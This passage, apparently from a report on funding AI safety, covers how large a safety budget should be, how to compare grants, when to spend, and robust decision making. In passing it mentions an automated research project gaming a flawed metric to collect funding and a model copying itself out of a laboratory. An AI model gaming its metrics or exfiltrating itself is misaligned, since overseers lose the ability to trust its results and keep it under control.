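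A safety budget should account for the harm from delaying advanced AI. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that rate, postponing it by a year would lead to as many expected American deaths as a 0.45% chance of extinction. A one-year slowdown would therefore have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.45 percentage points to save lives on balance, if every death counts equally. The threshold would be lower if we counted years of life lost instead of deaths, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old.

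### Why laboratories spend less than society would want

A frontier laboratory pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $340 billion to Americans alone. If the laboratory is worth $1 trillion, the programme protects $100 million of its owners' expected wealth, a tenth of what it costs. Counting the lives of 5,000 employees adds $5 million, so managers who care only about their shareholders will still turn the programme down.

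Economists call the part of the benefit or harm that falls on others an externality. Courts often deal with externalities by making companies pay for the damage they cause, but this can't work fully for a catastrophe. A company can lose no more than it owns, which is tiny compared with the harm, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Jones concludes that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

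Laboratories still have selfish reasons to do some safety work. Customers want models that follow instructions, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits or strict regulation. These incentives are strongest for preventing failures that customers notice and the company survives, and much weaker for preventing rare disasters, which accounts for most of the value in the calculations above.

Competition widens the gap. In Currie's draft thesis, two teams race to develop advanced AI, and the loser ends up with 30% less consumption than the winner. The leader would like to choose the level of AI use that is best for society, and with a large enough lead it can do so and still win. If its lead is small, the other team can overtake it by accepting slightly more risk, so the leader has to use more AI until overtaking it is no longer worth the danger to the other team. With half the lead needed for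 a safe outcome, the leader uses AI for the equivalent of 139 years instead of 40, and humanity's chance of survival drops from 67% to about 25%. Currie chose the numbers for illustration, and there is no clear way to measure the size of the lead in the real world.

Governments face the same temptation as companies. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people its safety spending protects live in other countries. Chevalier points out that other countries leave the United States and Europe to pay for nearly all asteroid defence. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, since a country that ignores the danger also gains economically. If one country restricts its laboratories, others might respond by speeding up.

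Cooperation between countries would make larger budgets worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, too little to justify paying the full cost alone. If several countries shared the cost, each could gain more than it paid.

Jones raises the idea of taxing the specialised chips that train and run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. A 1% levy on the roughly $1 trillion of worldwide AI investment expected in 2026 would raise about $10 billion, more than five times that year's expected safety grants. Every company paying the levy would help fund the research, so a careful laboratory would no longer lose ground to a careless one by doing so. The levy wouldn't stop companies from racing. Lashkari thinks economists still need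 to establish the size of the externalities before they can say how far private decisions fall short.

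## Comparing safety programmes and timing the spending

A funder can't use a national budget share to choose between grants. Jones's model can yield a recommended safety budget of 1% of GDP without separating useful programmes from useless ones. A foundation with $10 million can hardly change the national share. It has to compare what its money would add to each programme. Funding a group that would have found another donor adds little, however good the group's work is.

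If returns diminish, the best plan is to fund each programme until the next dollar would achieve the same in all of them. Finding that plan requires measuring every programme's results in the same unit.

### The quality-adjusted research year

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published models that measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. A participant's expected QARYs are

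*Q = E × A × ∫ h(t) × v(t) × w(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt*

over the next 60 years. *E* is a weight for the person's role and *A* is their ability relative to the average machine-learning researcher. Inside the integral, *h* is the share of a working year spent on research, *v* is the topic's relevance, *w* is productivity relative to the person's peak, *d* is a discount for later work and *k* is the chance that the person still works in AI. The programme's benefit is the participants' total with it minus their total without it.

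In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They start in two years and work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, they would have chosen topics of no use to safety. Each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

The full models track students through several stages, from a first serious step such as a research internship to a top PhD programme and a research job. A scientist has a weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. The average PhD graduate is worth about 0.67, and a 5% chance of becoming a professor would account for 0.5 of that.

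CAIS also values research 20% less for each year it is delayed. Young research fields often grow exponentially, so starting a topic a year earlier might give it 20% more researchers later on. This discount alone reduces the 58 years in the simple example to 2.9, so the programme produces 2.9 QARYs per million dollars. A student who finishes a PhD eight years from now would need to do six years of research to match one year done today. But some people think the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models and concepts. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, 0.23 years of the student's work would match one year done today.

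The table gives CAIS's estimates for these programmes and for three aimed at professionals, covered in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023).

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
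| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduate researchers | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Hypothetical: one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Hypothetical: one talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
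| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The top figure is hard to believe. The social event cost about $15 per participant, which implies that roughly 350 people attended and that each accounted for 0.4 QARYs, or about five months of a scientist's time. The estimate is this high because CAIS assumed that guests would shift their research very slightly towards safety for many years, and because it counted each professor ten times. The size of the shift is a guess. Even if the guess is right, a second social at the same conference would achieve much less than the first.

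The comparison with direct funding for researchers depends on other guesses. CAIS assumed that the hypothetical scientist had ten times the average ability and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so one year of the scientist's work counts as 100 QARYs before small deductions. With average ability, the scientist would produce 17 QARYs per million dollars, slightly fewer than the summer course. One commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* couldn't find the tenfold ability in the published parameter files, where every ability setting was 1. Another comment defended valuing a scientist at ten PhD students, arguing that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as a PhD student.

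CAIS called its assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and meant the models to support decisions without determining them. The rankings of the student programmes are more robust than the amounts. As CAIS added factors to the calculation, the figure for stipends went from 560 to 2,600, then 18,000, then 340, but stipends stayed between 37 and 72 times as cost-effective as Atlas.

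The estimates are also old. Someone who now thinks there is a 15% chance each year that AI makes human safety research obsolete would need to add this to the discount. A year of research today would then be worth about 22 years of research done eight years from now, and programmes for teenagers would look even worse.

### Grant evaluations since 2025

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes estimates of what its recommended charities achieve per dollar. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether AI safety had an equivalent, and several funders and researchers answered that it did not. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), who had previously worked at GiveWell, noted that GiveWell relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed, while a line of AI research can lose favour in a few years. Longview Philanthropy uses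 cost-effectiveness estimates to advise large donors, but Austin Chen of Manifund, a grant-making platform, thought such funders had little reason to publish their analyses because they will get money whether or not they do.

Chen and a colleague then tried to evaluate one kind of work that is easy to count. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, scored YouTube channels by

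*quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment*

The last three factors are subjective ratings of how influential the viewers are, how well the video conveys an important message, and how much the rater agrees with that message. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten unadjusted minutes per dollar.

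One creator objected that the analysis had understated his viewing figures tenfold and put his costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch replied that the cost was $26,000 if it included unpaid time, as he thought it should, which would lower the corrected score to about 120. They were arguing about views and dollars, which are far easier to measure than the effect of a research grant.

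A newer approach is to forecast what a grant would change. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* (2026) predicts a grantee's output at several levels of funding and compares it with the output if the grant is refused. For example, the Foresight Institute's AI centres in San Francisco and Berlin already had a funded group of researchers in 2026 and would produce work without a new grant, so FutureSearch credits the grant only with the additional work. These forecasts can later be scored, at least for the funding level the grantee receives.

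Other recent grants come with reasons instead of estimates. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 in 2026 to the EvalEval Coalition, which had built a data standard that makes test results comparable across models and laboratories. The grant pays for a public dashboard of those results. Founders Pledge argues that the grant fills a gap. A donor can check that claim, but it doesn't show whether the money would have done more elsewhere.

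### From research years to lower risk

These units don't measure risk reduction, so to use QARYs in the formula for the value of spending, a funder has to know what share of the risk one QARY removes. With the first section's loss of $100 trillion and a 1% risk, a programme that produces 140 QARYs per million dollars breaks even if each QARY removes one part in 140 million of that risk. Ten thousand QARYs would then have to remove only 0.007% of it. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether safety research achieves it, and research that no laboratory adopts may not.

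Companies may also respond to safety research in ways that cancel its benefit. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* makes this argument about doing or funding safety work that is commercially useful to AI companies. For example, if a new technique makes each deployed model 20% less dangerous and the company responds by deploying 25% more, the total danger is unchanged, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The argument applies much less to work that helps prevent extinction but has little commercial value. QARYs don't reflect this distinction, and they assign no value to work by politicians or lobbyists.

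### What funders use instead

Funders can ask experts to compare outputs directly. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (Alexander, 2024) used 50 responses, in which people valued various outputs relative to one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme like MATS. One of those outputs was $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, and its rating implied that a researcher was worth about $125,000. According to a comment on the survey, adding a place at MATS costs only roughly $20,000 to $25,000.

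Taken literally, these figures imply that funders should pay for many more places, but Alexander asked about a typical graduate, and the next person MATS would admit is probably weaker. The commenter also thought that researchers who fit the same description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If so, an average price is a poor guide to the value of any particular person.

A funder can also compare a proposal with its past grants, and reject the proposal if it looks worse than the weakest grant the funder would make again. The funder then doesn't have to estimate the effect on risk, but any mistakes it made in judging the old grants carry over. Another option is to let experts choose the grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants chosen by 22 experts, totalling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant.

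Disagreement about the danger is a reason to fund more than one kind of safety work. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Neel Nanda suggested estimating a grant's effect separately under each worldview. Suppose technical research helps only if one view is right, which has a 70% chance, and policy work helps only if the other view is right. If benefits rise with the square root of spending, the best split is 84% to research and 16% to policy. Policy gets some money because the first dollars spent on it do a lot of good. If benefits rose in proportion to spending, all the money would go to research.

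### Cook and Corlouer's model of when to spend

A funder who has chosen its programmes still has to decide how quickly to spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine one funder who controls all the philanthropic money meant for AI risk, about $4 billion at the time. It can buy research or influence over how developers build AGI. With their default values, the three stocks change as follows:

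*dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I*

*dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R*

*dI/dt = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I*

*M* is money, *R* is research, *I* is influence, and *x_R* and *x_I* are yearly spending on research and influence. The return on savings, *r*, starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%. Research slowly becomes outdated, while influence loses half its value in 2.8 years. The factor *c* falls over time because competitors make influence more expensive.

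The exponents make hurried spending very inefficient. Doubling research spending in a year raises that year's new research by only 23%. Spreading $100 million evenly over ten years therefore buys five times as much research as spending it all in one year, ignoring any research that becomes outdated.

Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, *S*, in which neither can fully replace the other. The funder then maximises

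*U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × exp(−0.02t) dt*

*Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l × (S − S₀)))*

where *p(t)* is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t* and *Q* is the chance that it goes well. The 2% discount covers other disasters that would make the work useless. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve, with *l* and *S₀* setting its steepness and midpoint. A funder far below the steep part gains little from small purchases and may do better to save until it can reach that part.

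The table shows the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much higher *U* is under the best schedule than under steady spending of 4% a year. If AGI had arrived in 2022, it would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
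| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 6–8% (6%) | 5–9% (2%) |

The ranges reflect inconsistent figures in Cook and Corlouer's text. They generally advised spending at least 5% a year, and estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. They warned that earlier proposals to spend just over 1% could do up to 40% worse than the best schedule. These gains and losses are relative changes in *U*, which was 0.317 with their standard inputs, so a 15% improvement would add only about four percentage points to the discounted chance of success.

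The years in the table have to be read relative to 2022, when a 2030 median was eight years away. The Metaculus median for general AI is now about six years away. The latest median from AI Impacts' researchers, 2042, is closer to the old 2040 case. It is hard to tell whether funders are still spending too slowly, because that depends on how much capital they have set aside. The $1.8 billion in grants expected for 2026 would be 5% of a $36 billion fund but 35% of a $5 billion one.

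### How far to trust the schedule

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he drew nearly all of them at random instead of fixing them, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they suggest that the higher rates in the table suit only a funder who is confident about both the date and the difficulty.

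Cook and Corlouer are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much extra spending helps. A 10% increase in funding raises *U* from 0.317 to 0.332. If failure is measured as 1 − *U*, that increase cuts failure by about 2%, whereas Jones's lower-bound elasticity implies a cut of 0.1%.

Their growth estimate shows how fragile such inputs can be. They started from $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, weeks after they published. Without his money, growth since 2015 would have been about 6% a year instead of about 18%. Slower growth makes saving less attractive, but in the model it also lowers the best spending rate, because the fund has to last.

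Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it treats outside research. It has no separate source of safety research by academics or companies, which matters most if AGI is far off. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that AI progress doesn't change the cost of safety research. The second assumption looks much worse in 2026 than it did in 2022.

### A dollar now or a dollar later

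A two-period example shows the basic choice. A dollar spent now buys one unit of safety, which helps whenever the critical date comes. A saved dollar buys *G* units in the second period but is worthless if the date comes first, which has probability *q*. Spending now wins if

*1 > (1 − q) × G*, or *q > 1 − 1/G*

If the first period lasts five years and savings earn 8.5% a year, *G* is 1.5, so spending now is better when the chance of early arrival is above 33%. Cheaper safety work in the second period raises the threshold.

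| Price of safety work in five years | *G* | Spend now if early arrival is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.5 | 33% |
| Half | 3 | 67% |
| A tenth | 15 | 93% |

Someone who accepts Metaculus's median date would put the chance of arrival within five years at somewhat under 50%. They should spend now if prices stay the same, but save if safety work will soon cost half as much. At constant prices, spending now is better if the chance of arrival is above 33%. That threshold rises to 39% if early research loses 14% of its value by the second period.

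With diminishing returns, the funder should spend some of the money now and save the rest. Suppose each period's benefit is the square root of the money spent in it, the price stays the same and the chance of early arrival is 20%. Under the simple rule, the funder would save everything, but the best plan is to spend 51% now.

### The case for waiting

One reason to wait is to learn more before spending. By 2028, it should be clearer whether AI research has kept accelerating and which safety techniques work on stronger models. This argument assumes that the information will arrive before the critical date and that other people will produce it. If the funder's own grants are the main way to learn what works, the funder will learn little by waiting. The next section shows how to put a value on such information.

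AI labour is a stronger reason to wait. If AI could do most safety research as cheaply as in the $18,000 Claude demonstration described in the first section, money saved until then would buy much more of it. Cook and Corlouer assumed instead that last-minute spending would add little. In their model, doubling research spending once funders know that AGI is near yields only 3.5% more new research, because few people would have the skills and access to help. AI systems that can do the research could remove much of that limit.

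Saving money to spend on AI labour later works only if AI becomes useful for safety research long enough before it becomes dangerous. Fast progress makes both happen sooner, so it doesn't necessarily lengthen the interval between them. Funders also have to be able to buy the labour and trust the results. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a staff member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research writing in a personal capacity, judges current models to be good at coding but quite bad at producing new ideas in safety research. The saved money may therefore buy a great deal of testing and monitoring but little of the conceptual work that safety also needs.

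### The case for acting now

Training researchers takes years, and a funder can't hire experienced people at short notice. In Cook and Corlouer's second model, a funder therefore builds up people, skills and trust, then uses them mostly around the time AGI is expected. The case for funding training now depends on AGI arriving neither too early nor too late. If it arrives in 2029, a PhD student who starts now will finish too late, and if it arrives in 2050, a funder could wait several years before paying for the training. The case also fails if AI replaces the researchers before they finish training.

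Some opportunities are lost if a funder waits. A government may close an agency that tests AI models, or a thief may copy a model that a laboratory failed to secure, and money saved for later can't undo either event. Founders Pledge similarly argues that the capacity to evaluate AI is worthless if the institutions that use it are dismantled. But to justify spending now, a funder needs to name an event that a grant could plausibly change. The possibility of irreversible harm isn't enough, because it also applies to harms that only later research could prevent.

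Influence may also become more expensive. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy 2% as much. This is a reason to fund policy work early, even if AI later makes technical research cheap, provided the influence lasts. If influence has the half-life they use, 2.8 years, most of what a funder buys today will be gone by 2030 unless the funder keeps paying to maintain it.

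A funder can commit money in stages instead of choosing one date for all of it. The Apollo staff member proposes grants that grow as an automated research project shows results. The first might be $5 million, of which $3 million pays for computing power. If an agreed measure of safety keeps improving as spending rises, a $14 million grant follows, then one of $108 million, perhaps within months. If 30% of projects pass the first check and half of those pass the second, the expected cost per project is about $25 million, compared with $127 million for committing to all three stages at the start. But if the measure is flawed, a project could learn to raise its score without making AI safer, pass both checks and collect the full amount.

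## Choosing a budget that holds up across many futures

Paying for a project in stages limits what a funder loses if that project fails, but a whole budget can fail in more ways. Lempert offers robust decision making (RDM) as an alternative to relying on predictions. In RDM, planners find the conditions in which a plan fails and revise the plan. He demonstrates it on a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

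### How robust decision making works

The analyst first lists the options, the uncertain quantities and a measure of success, and builds a model that connects them. The analyst then uses the model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. The analyst need not assign probabilities to the futures at this stage. According to Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery*, failure can mean missing a performance goal or doing much worse than the best plan for that future.

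The $5 billion programme from the first section, with its loss of $100 trillion, can be tested across many futures. In these futures, *p* ranges from 0.1% to 1% and *e* from 0.5% to 5%, from the pessimistic pair to the optimistic one. The futures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of *p* or *e* gets the same number of them. The programme fails if its expected benefit is smaller than its cost, which happens in half of the futures.

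A board can't do much with a list of thousands of failures, so the analyst looks for a simple description of them. This step is called scenario discovery. An algorithm searches for a "box", meaning a set of limits on the uncertain quantities, that contains many of the failures and little else. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, defines two measures of a box's quality:

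*coverage = failures inside the box / all failures*

*density = failures inside the box / all futures inside the box*

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below 0.32% | 75% | 75% |
| *p* below 0.32% and *e* below 1.6% | 50% | 100% |
| *p* below 0.5% and *e* below 2.5% | 82% | 84% |

The second box contains only failures, but it misses half of all failures. The third is probably the most useful to a board, though it takes two conditions to describe. Bryant's third measure, interpretability, falls as the number of boxes and conditions grows. He says no formula settles the trade-off in general, so the software offers many boxes for people to choose from.

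EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* reworks a published analysis of 882 runs of a biomass energy model, 89 of which were cases of interest. The first box contained 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, but it limited six inputs and missed almost half of the 89. A looser box with four limits had 75% coverage and 77% density. One of those limits had about a 16% chance of being an accident, according to a statistical check. Dropping it left a three-limit box with 76% coverage and 72% density. The algorithm couldn't find a good second box for the other 21 cases.

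The analyst then revises the plan. In the AI example, the programme fails by wasting money when the danger is modest and the work does little. The funder could commit $1 billion first and release the other $4 billion only if trials suggest that the programme removes more than 2.5% of the risk. The analyst would test this version against the same futures to see where it fails, perhaps where progress is so fast that the trials finish too late. The analyst repeats the cycle until the funder can accept or can't avoid the remaining failures.

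Info-gap analysis measures how wrong the best estimate can be before a plan stops being good enough. The optimistic estimate for the $5 billion programme gives a benefit of $50 billion. If both *p* and *e* are too high by a factor of *k*, the benefit falls to $50 billion / *k*², which still covers the cost as long as *k* is below about 3.2. The funder would prefer the plan that tolerates the largest error. The method's weakness is that it measures error from a single estimate. In the pessimistic pair, both *p* and *e* are ten times lower, which is well beyond a tolerance of 3.2.

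### Three rules and one table

Usually every plan fails in at least one future, so the funder still needs a rule for choosing among them. The table gives invented losses, in billions of dollars, for three budgets and three speeds of AI progress. Each loss is the budget plus the expected harm that remains.

| Budget | Slow | Middle | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 8 | 30 | 17 |
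| Medium | 4 | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| High | 9 | 9 | 13 | 7 |

A budget's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the budgets would have in that future. If progress is fast, the low budget loses 30 and the high budget loses 13, so the low budget's regret is 17. A funder who wants to minimize the maximum regret picks the medium budget, while one who wants to minimize the worst loss picks the high budget, because its worst loss is 13, compared with 18 for the medium budget and 30 for the low one.

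The third rule, expected loss, needs probabilities.

| Chance of slow, middle, fast | Low | Medium | High | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 12 | 8.5 | 10 | Medium |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 4.9 | 5.2 | 9.2 | Low |

Under the worst-loss rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, only a budget's worst outcome matters, so considering a hopeless future can change the choice. Suppose the funder adds a future in which a catastrophe happens whatever anyone spends, with losses of 100, 102 and 107 for the low, medium and high budgets. The worst-loss rule now picks the low budget, since spending more only adds to the worst loss. The regrets in that future are only 0, 2 and 7, so the regret rule still picks the medium budget.

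*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an action's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best choice in any state. This assumes that a funder should judge a budget against the other options it had, so the result depends on which options are listed. For example, suppose the list also included an emergency programme with losses of 40, 30 and 5. Hardly anyone would choose it, but it would lower the smallest possible loss under fast progress from 13 to 5. The largest regret would then rise to 13 for the medium budget but only to 8 for the high budget, so minimising maximum regret would favour the high budget instead of the medium one.

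RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) is closer to a regret argument than to a case for the worst-loss rule, despite its title, because it warns that steps that seem unnecessary today will seem self-evident in hindsight.

Comparing budgets by expected loss makes sense only if the probabilities are meaningful and a small saving in a likely future can make up for a large loss in an unlikely one. The probabilities don't always have to be precise. For example, if the chance of slow progress is 70%, the low budget is best only while the chance of fast progress is below 8%, so a rough estimate may be enough to rule it in or out.

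Climate researchers have applied the regret rule with actual models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best policy for each state of the world, calculates the regret of every policy in every state, and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It also tries minimising average regret, which gives the same choice as minimising expected loss with equal weights, because a policy's average regret equals its average loss minus a constant.

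### What a forecast or evaluation is worth

If the funder could learn the speed of progress before setting the budget, it would choose low, medium or high as appropriate and lose 2, 6 or 13. With the first set of probabilities, the expected loss would be

*0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 13 = 6.75*

Without the information, the best the funder can do is 8.5, so the value of perfect information is 8.5 − 6.75 = $1.75 billion. No forecast or evaluation that only helps with this decision can be worth more. This is also the expected regret of the medium budget. Even with the second set of probabilities, where slow progress looks likely, perfect information is worth $1.35 billion, mostly because of the small chance that progress is fast when the budget is low.

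Real evaluations are worth less than a perfect one. Suppose a test gives an alarm in 80% of fast futures and 20% of other futures. After an alarm, the chance of fast progress rises from 25% to 57%, and the high budget becomes best. Without an alarm, the medium budget stays best. The test lowers the expected loss by 0.45, to 8.05, so it is worth about a quarter as much as a perfect test.

A test that gives an alarm in 60% of fast futures and 40% of the others is informative but worth nothing, because its alarm raises the chance of fast progress only to a third and the funder would still choose the medium budget. An alarm changes the choice only if it is more than 2.2 times as likely under fast progress as otherwise. The breakpoint test in the earlier section on measuring capability has a ratio of at most about 2.6, and even if it never missed a fast future, it would be worth only about 0.2.

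Before paying for an evaluation, a funder should therefore ask which budget it would set after each possible result. Sarma and colleagues advise funders to support research that reduces uncertainty relevant to decisions. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict AI's acceleration and social effects under various hypothetical evaluation results. If such forecasts hardly differ between results, the evaluation is unlikely to help much in setting a budget, even if it is scientifically interesting. But a result that changes no budget may still help a laboratory decide whether to release a model.

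### The option to expand later

A funder may also be able to start small and spend more once the speed of progress is clear. Suppose it can raise its budget after a year but can't recover money already spent. Raising the budget late leads to a larger loss than choosing the larger budget at the start. The table gives expected losses with the first set of probabilities.

| Extra loss from expanding late | Start low | Start medium |
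|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.75 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

If expanding late adds less than 1, the funder should start with the low budget, even though it was the worst of the three when the choice was final. If expanding late adds between 1 and 5, the funder should start with the medium budget and expand if progress is fast. If it adds 5, the option to expand is worthless.

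Having trained staff, legal powers and contracts ready in advance might reduce the extra loss of expanding late from 3 to 1, which would lower the best expected loss from 8.0 to 7.5. That preparation is worth up to 0.5, even if the funder never uses it. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, which would put the funder near the bottom of the table.

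An adaptive plan specifies in advance what to watch and what reading should trigger a change, with enough time left to act. Suppose a funder wants defences ready before AI can complete a month-long cyberattack of 167 working hours, and building them takes a year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so the funder should start building when it reaches about 21 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a work week already exceeds that.

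False alarms can make an automatic trigger worse than none. Suppose the funder starts with the medium budget and always moves to the high one after an alarm that has an 80% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, with an extra loss of 2 for expanding late. Its expected loss is 8.75, compared with 8.5 if it ignores the alarm. At the same detection rate, the trigger helps only if false alarms occur in fewer than about one in seven of the futures the alarm isn't meant to detect. Reviewing each alarm before expanding, as suggested in the section on scenarios, could filter out some false alarms.

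Triggers also need good data. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that adaptive governance needs up-to-date information on the systems it governs, and that policymakers should seek it out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A funder whose trigger relies on such data may learn too late, or never, that it should have acted.

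### Three applications to AI policy

Nobody seems to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI safety budget. Jones's simulations come closest, but they don't test one budget across all the futures.

A 2026 project proposal describes a tool that AI governance lacks, an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures. A founder with experience in policy and computation would write the model, and think tanks would adapt it to test their own plans, possibly with help from a consultancy. They might, for example, plan for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where the right response could depend on whether chip factories survive, what the US has stockpiled and how the Dutch government treats exports of chipmaking equipment. Even a few such factors produce too many combinations to cover with hand-written scenarios.

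The proposal contains no model and no results, and it leaves open whether think tanks have the staff to use such a model. It also warns that if many organisations adapt the same model, they may all overlook the same danger, whereas today their plans at least fail in different ways.

Mengesha (2026) recommends RDM in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* but doesn't run it either. He argues that laboratories' safety policies have clear internal triggers for preventing harm but include little about how laboratories, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, no existing policy has an explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but can't improve itself.

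Mengesha's solution is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was. Knowing how others intend to respond might prevent a similar collapse in cooperation on AI safety, but this is an argument by analogy.

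Mengesha acknowledges that the registry has weaknesses. An organisation may file an impressive plan that it can't or won't carry out, and companies may try to keep awkward scenarios off the list. If triggers are badly set, false alarms create pressure to relax standards, and missed alarms let harm build up. A conditional commitment can even reduce safety. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow weaker safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

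The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes the most concrete proposals. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents the IFP's 23 "low-regret" recommendations in full. Each should target serious and irreversible harms and be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. None should slow the spread of existing AI, penalise careful developers or create a regulator that others could misuse.

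IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. If CAISI provided the imperfect test described above, the test would be worth $450 million under the invented loss table, which is more than five years of funding at $84 million a year. Comparing CAISI's actual value with its budget would require a loss table based on real estimates.

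Several of IFP's recommendations would give the US options to act later without committing it now. IFP wants the US to develop technology for verifying how countries use AI chips before deciding whether it needs an agreement with its rivals. The technology would let the parties check each other's compliance. CAISI would also draw up thresholds beyond which companies would consider moving people and computing power from automated AI research to safety work or useful applications. IFP doesn't claim that present conditions justify such a shift.

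The case for these policies is qualitative, and none of the five criteria requires calculating a regret. "Low-regret" here mostly means that a policy costs little if the danger turns out to be small, which covers only one column of the loss table. The low budget has no regret if progress is slow but the largest regret of the three if progress is fast. IFP partly recognises this when it calls $84 million a minimum and says that managing a response to automated AI research would probably require far more money. Its recommendations are a sensible place to start, but they don't show how much spending would be enough.

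### Whether probabilities come back in

RDM postpones assigning probabilities, but the choice of futures can introduce them unnoticed. The $5 billion programme in the example fails in half of the futures because the analyst spaced them evenly on a logarithmic scale. With even spacing on an ordinary scale, it fails in only 17% of them, and the density of the third box falls from 84% to 63%. Nobody stated a probability in either case, but a board that hears "it fails in half of the futures" will probably take that to mean a 50% chance of failure.

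Worst-case and regret rules don't count futures, so spacing affects them less. Their results depend on which futures are on the list. Adding a runaway future with losses of 90, 60 and 40 changes the regret rule's choice from medium to high. Leaving that future out has the same effect on the choice as giving it a probability of zero. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the minimax approach to policy choice, explains that the analyst must restrict the possible states and choose a loss function before calculating.

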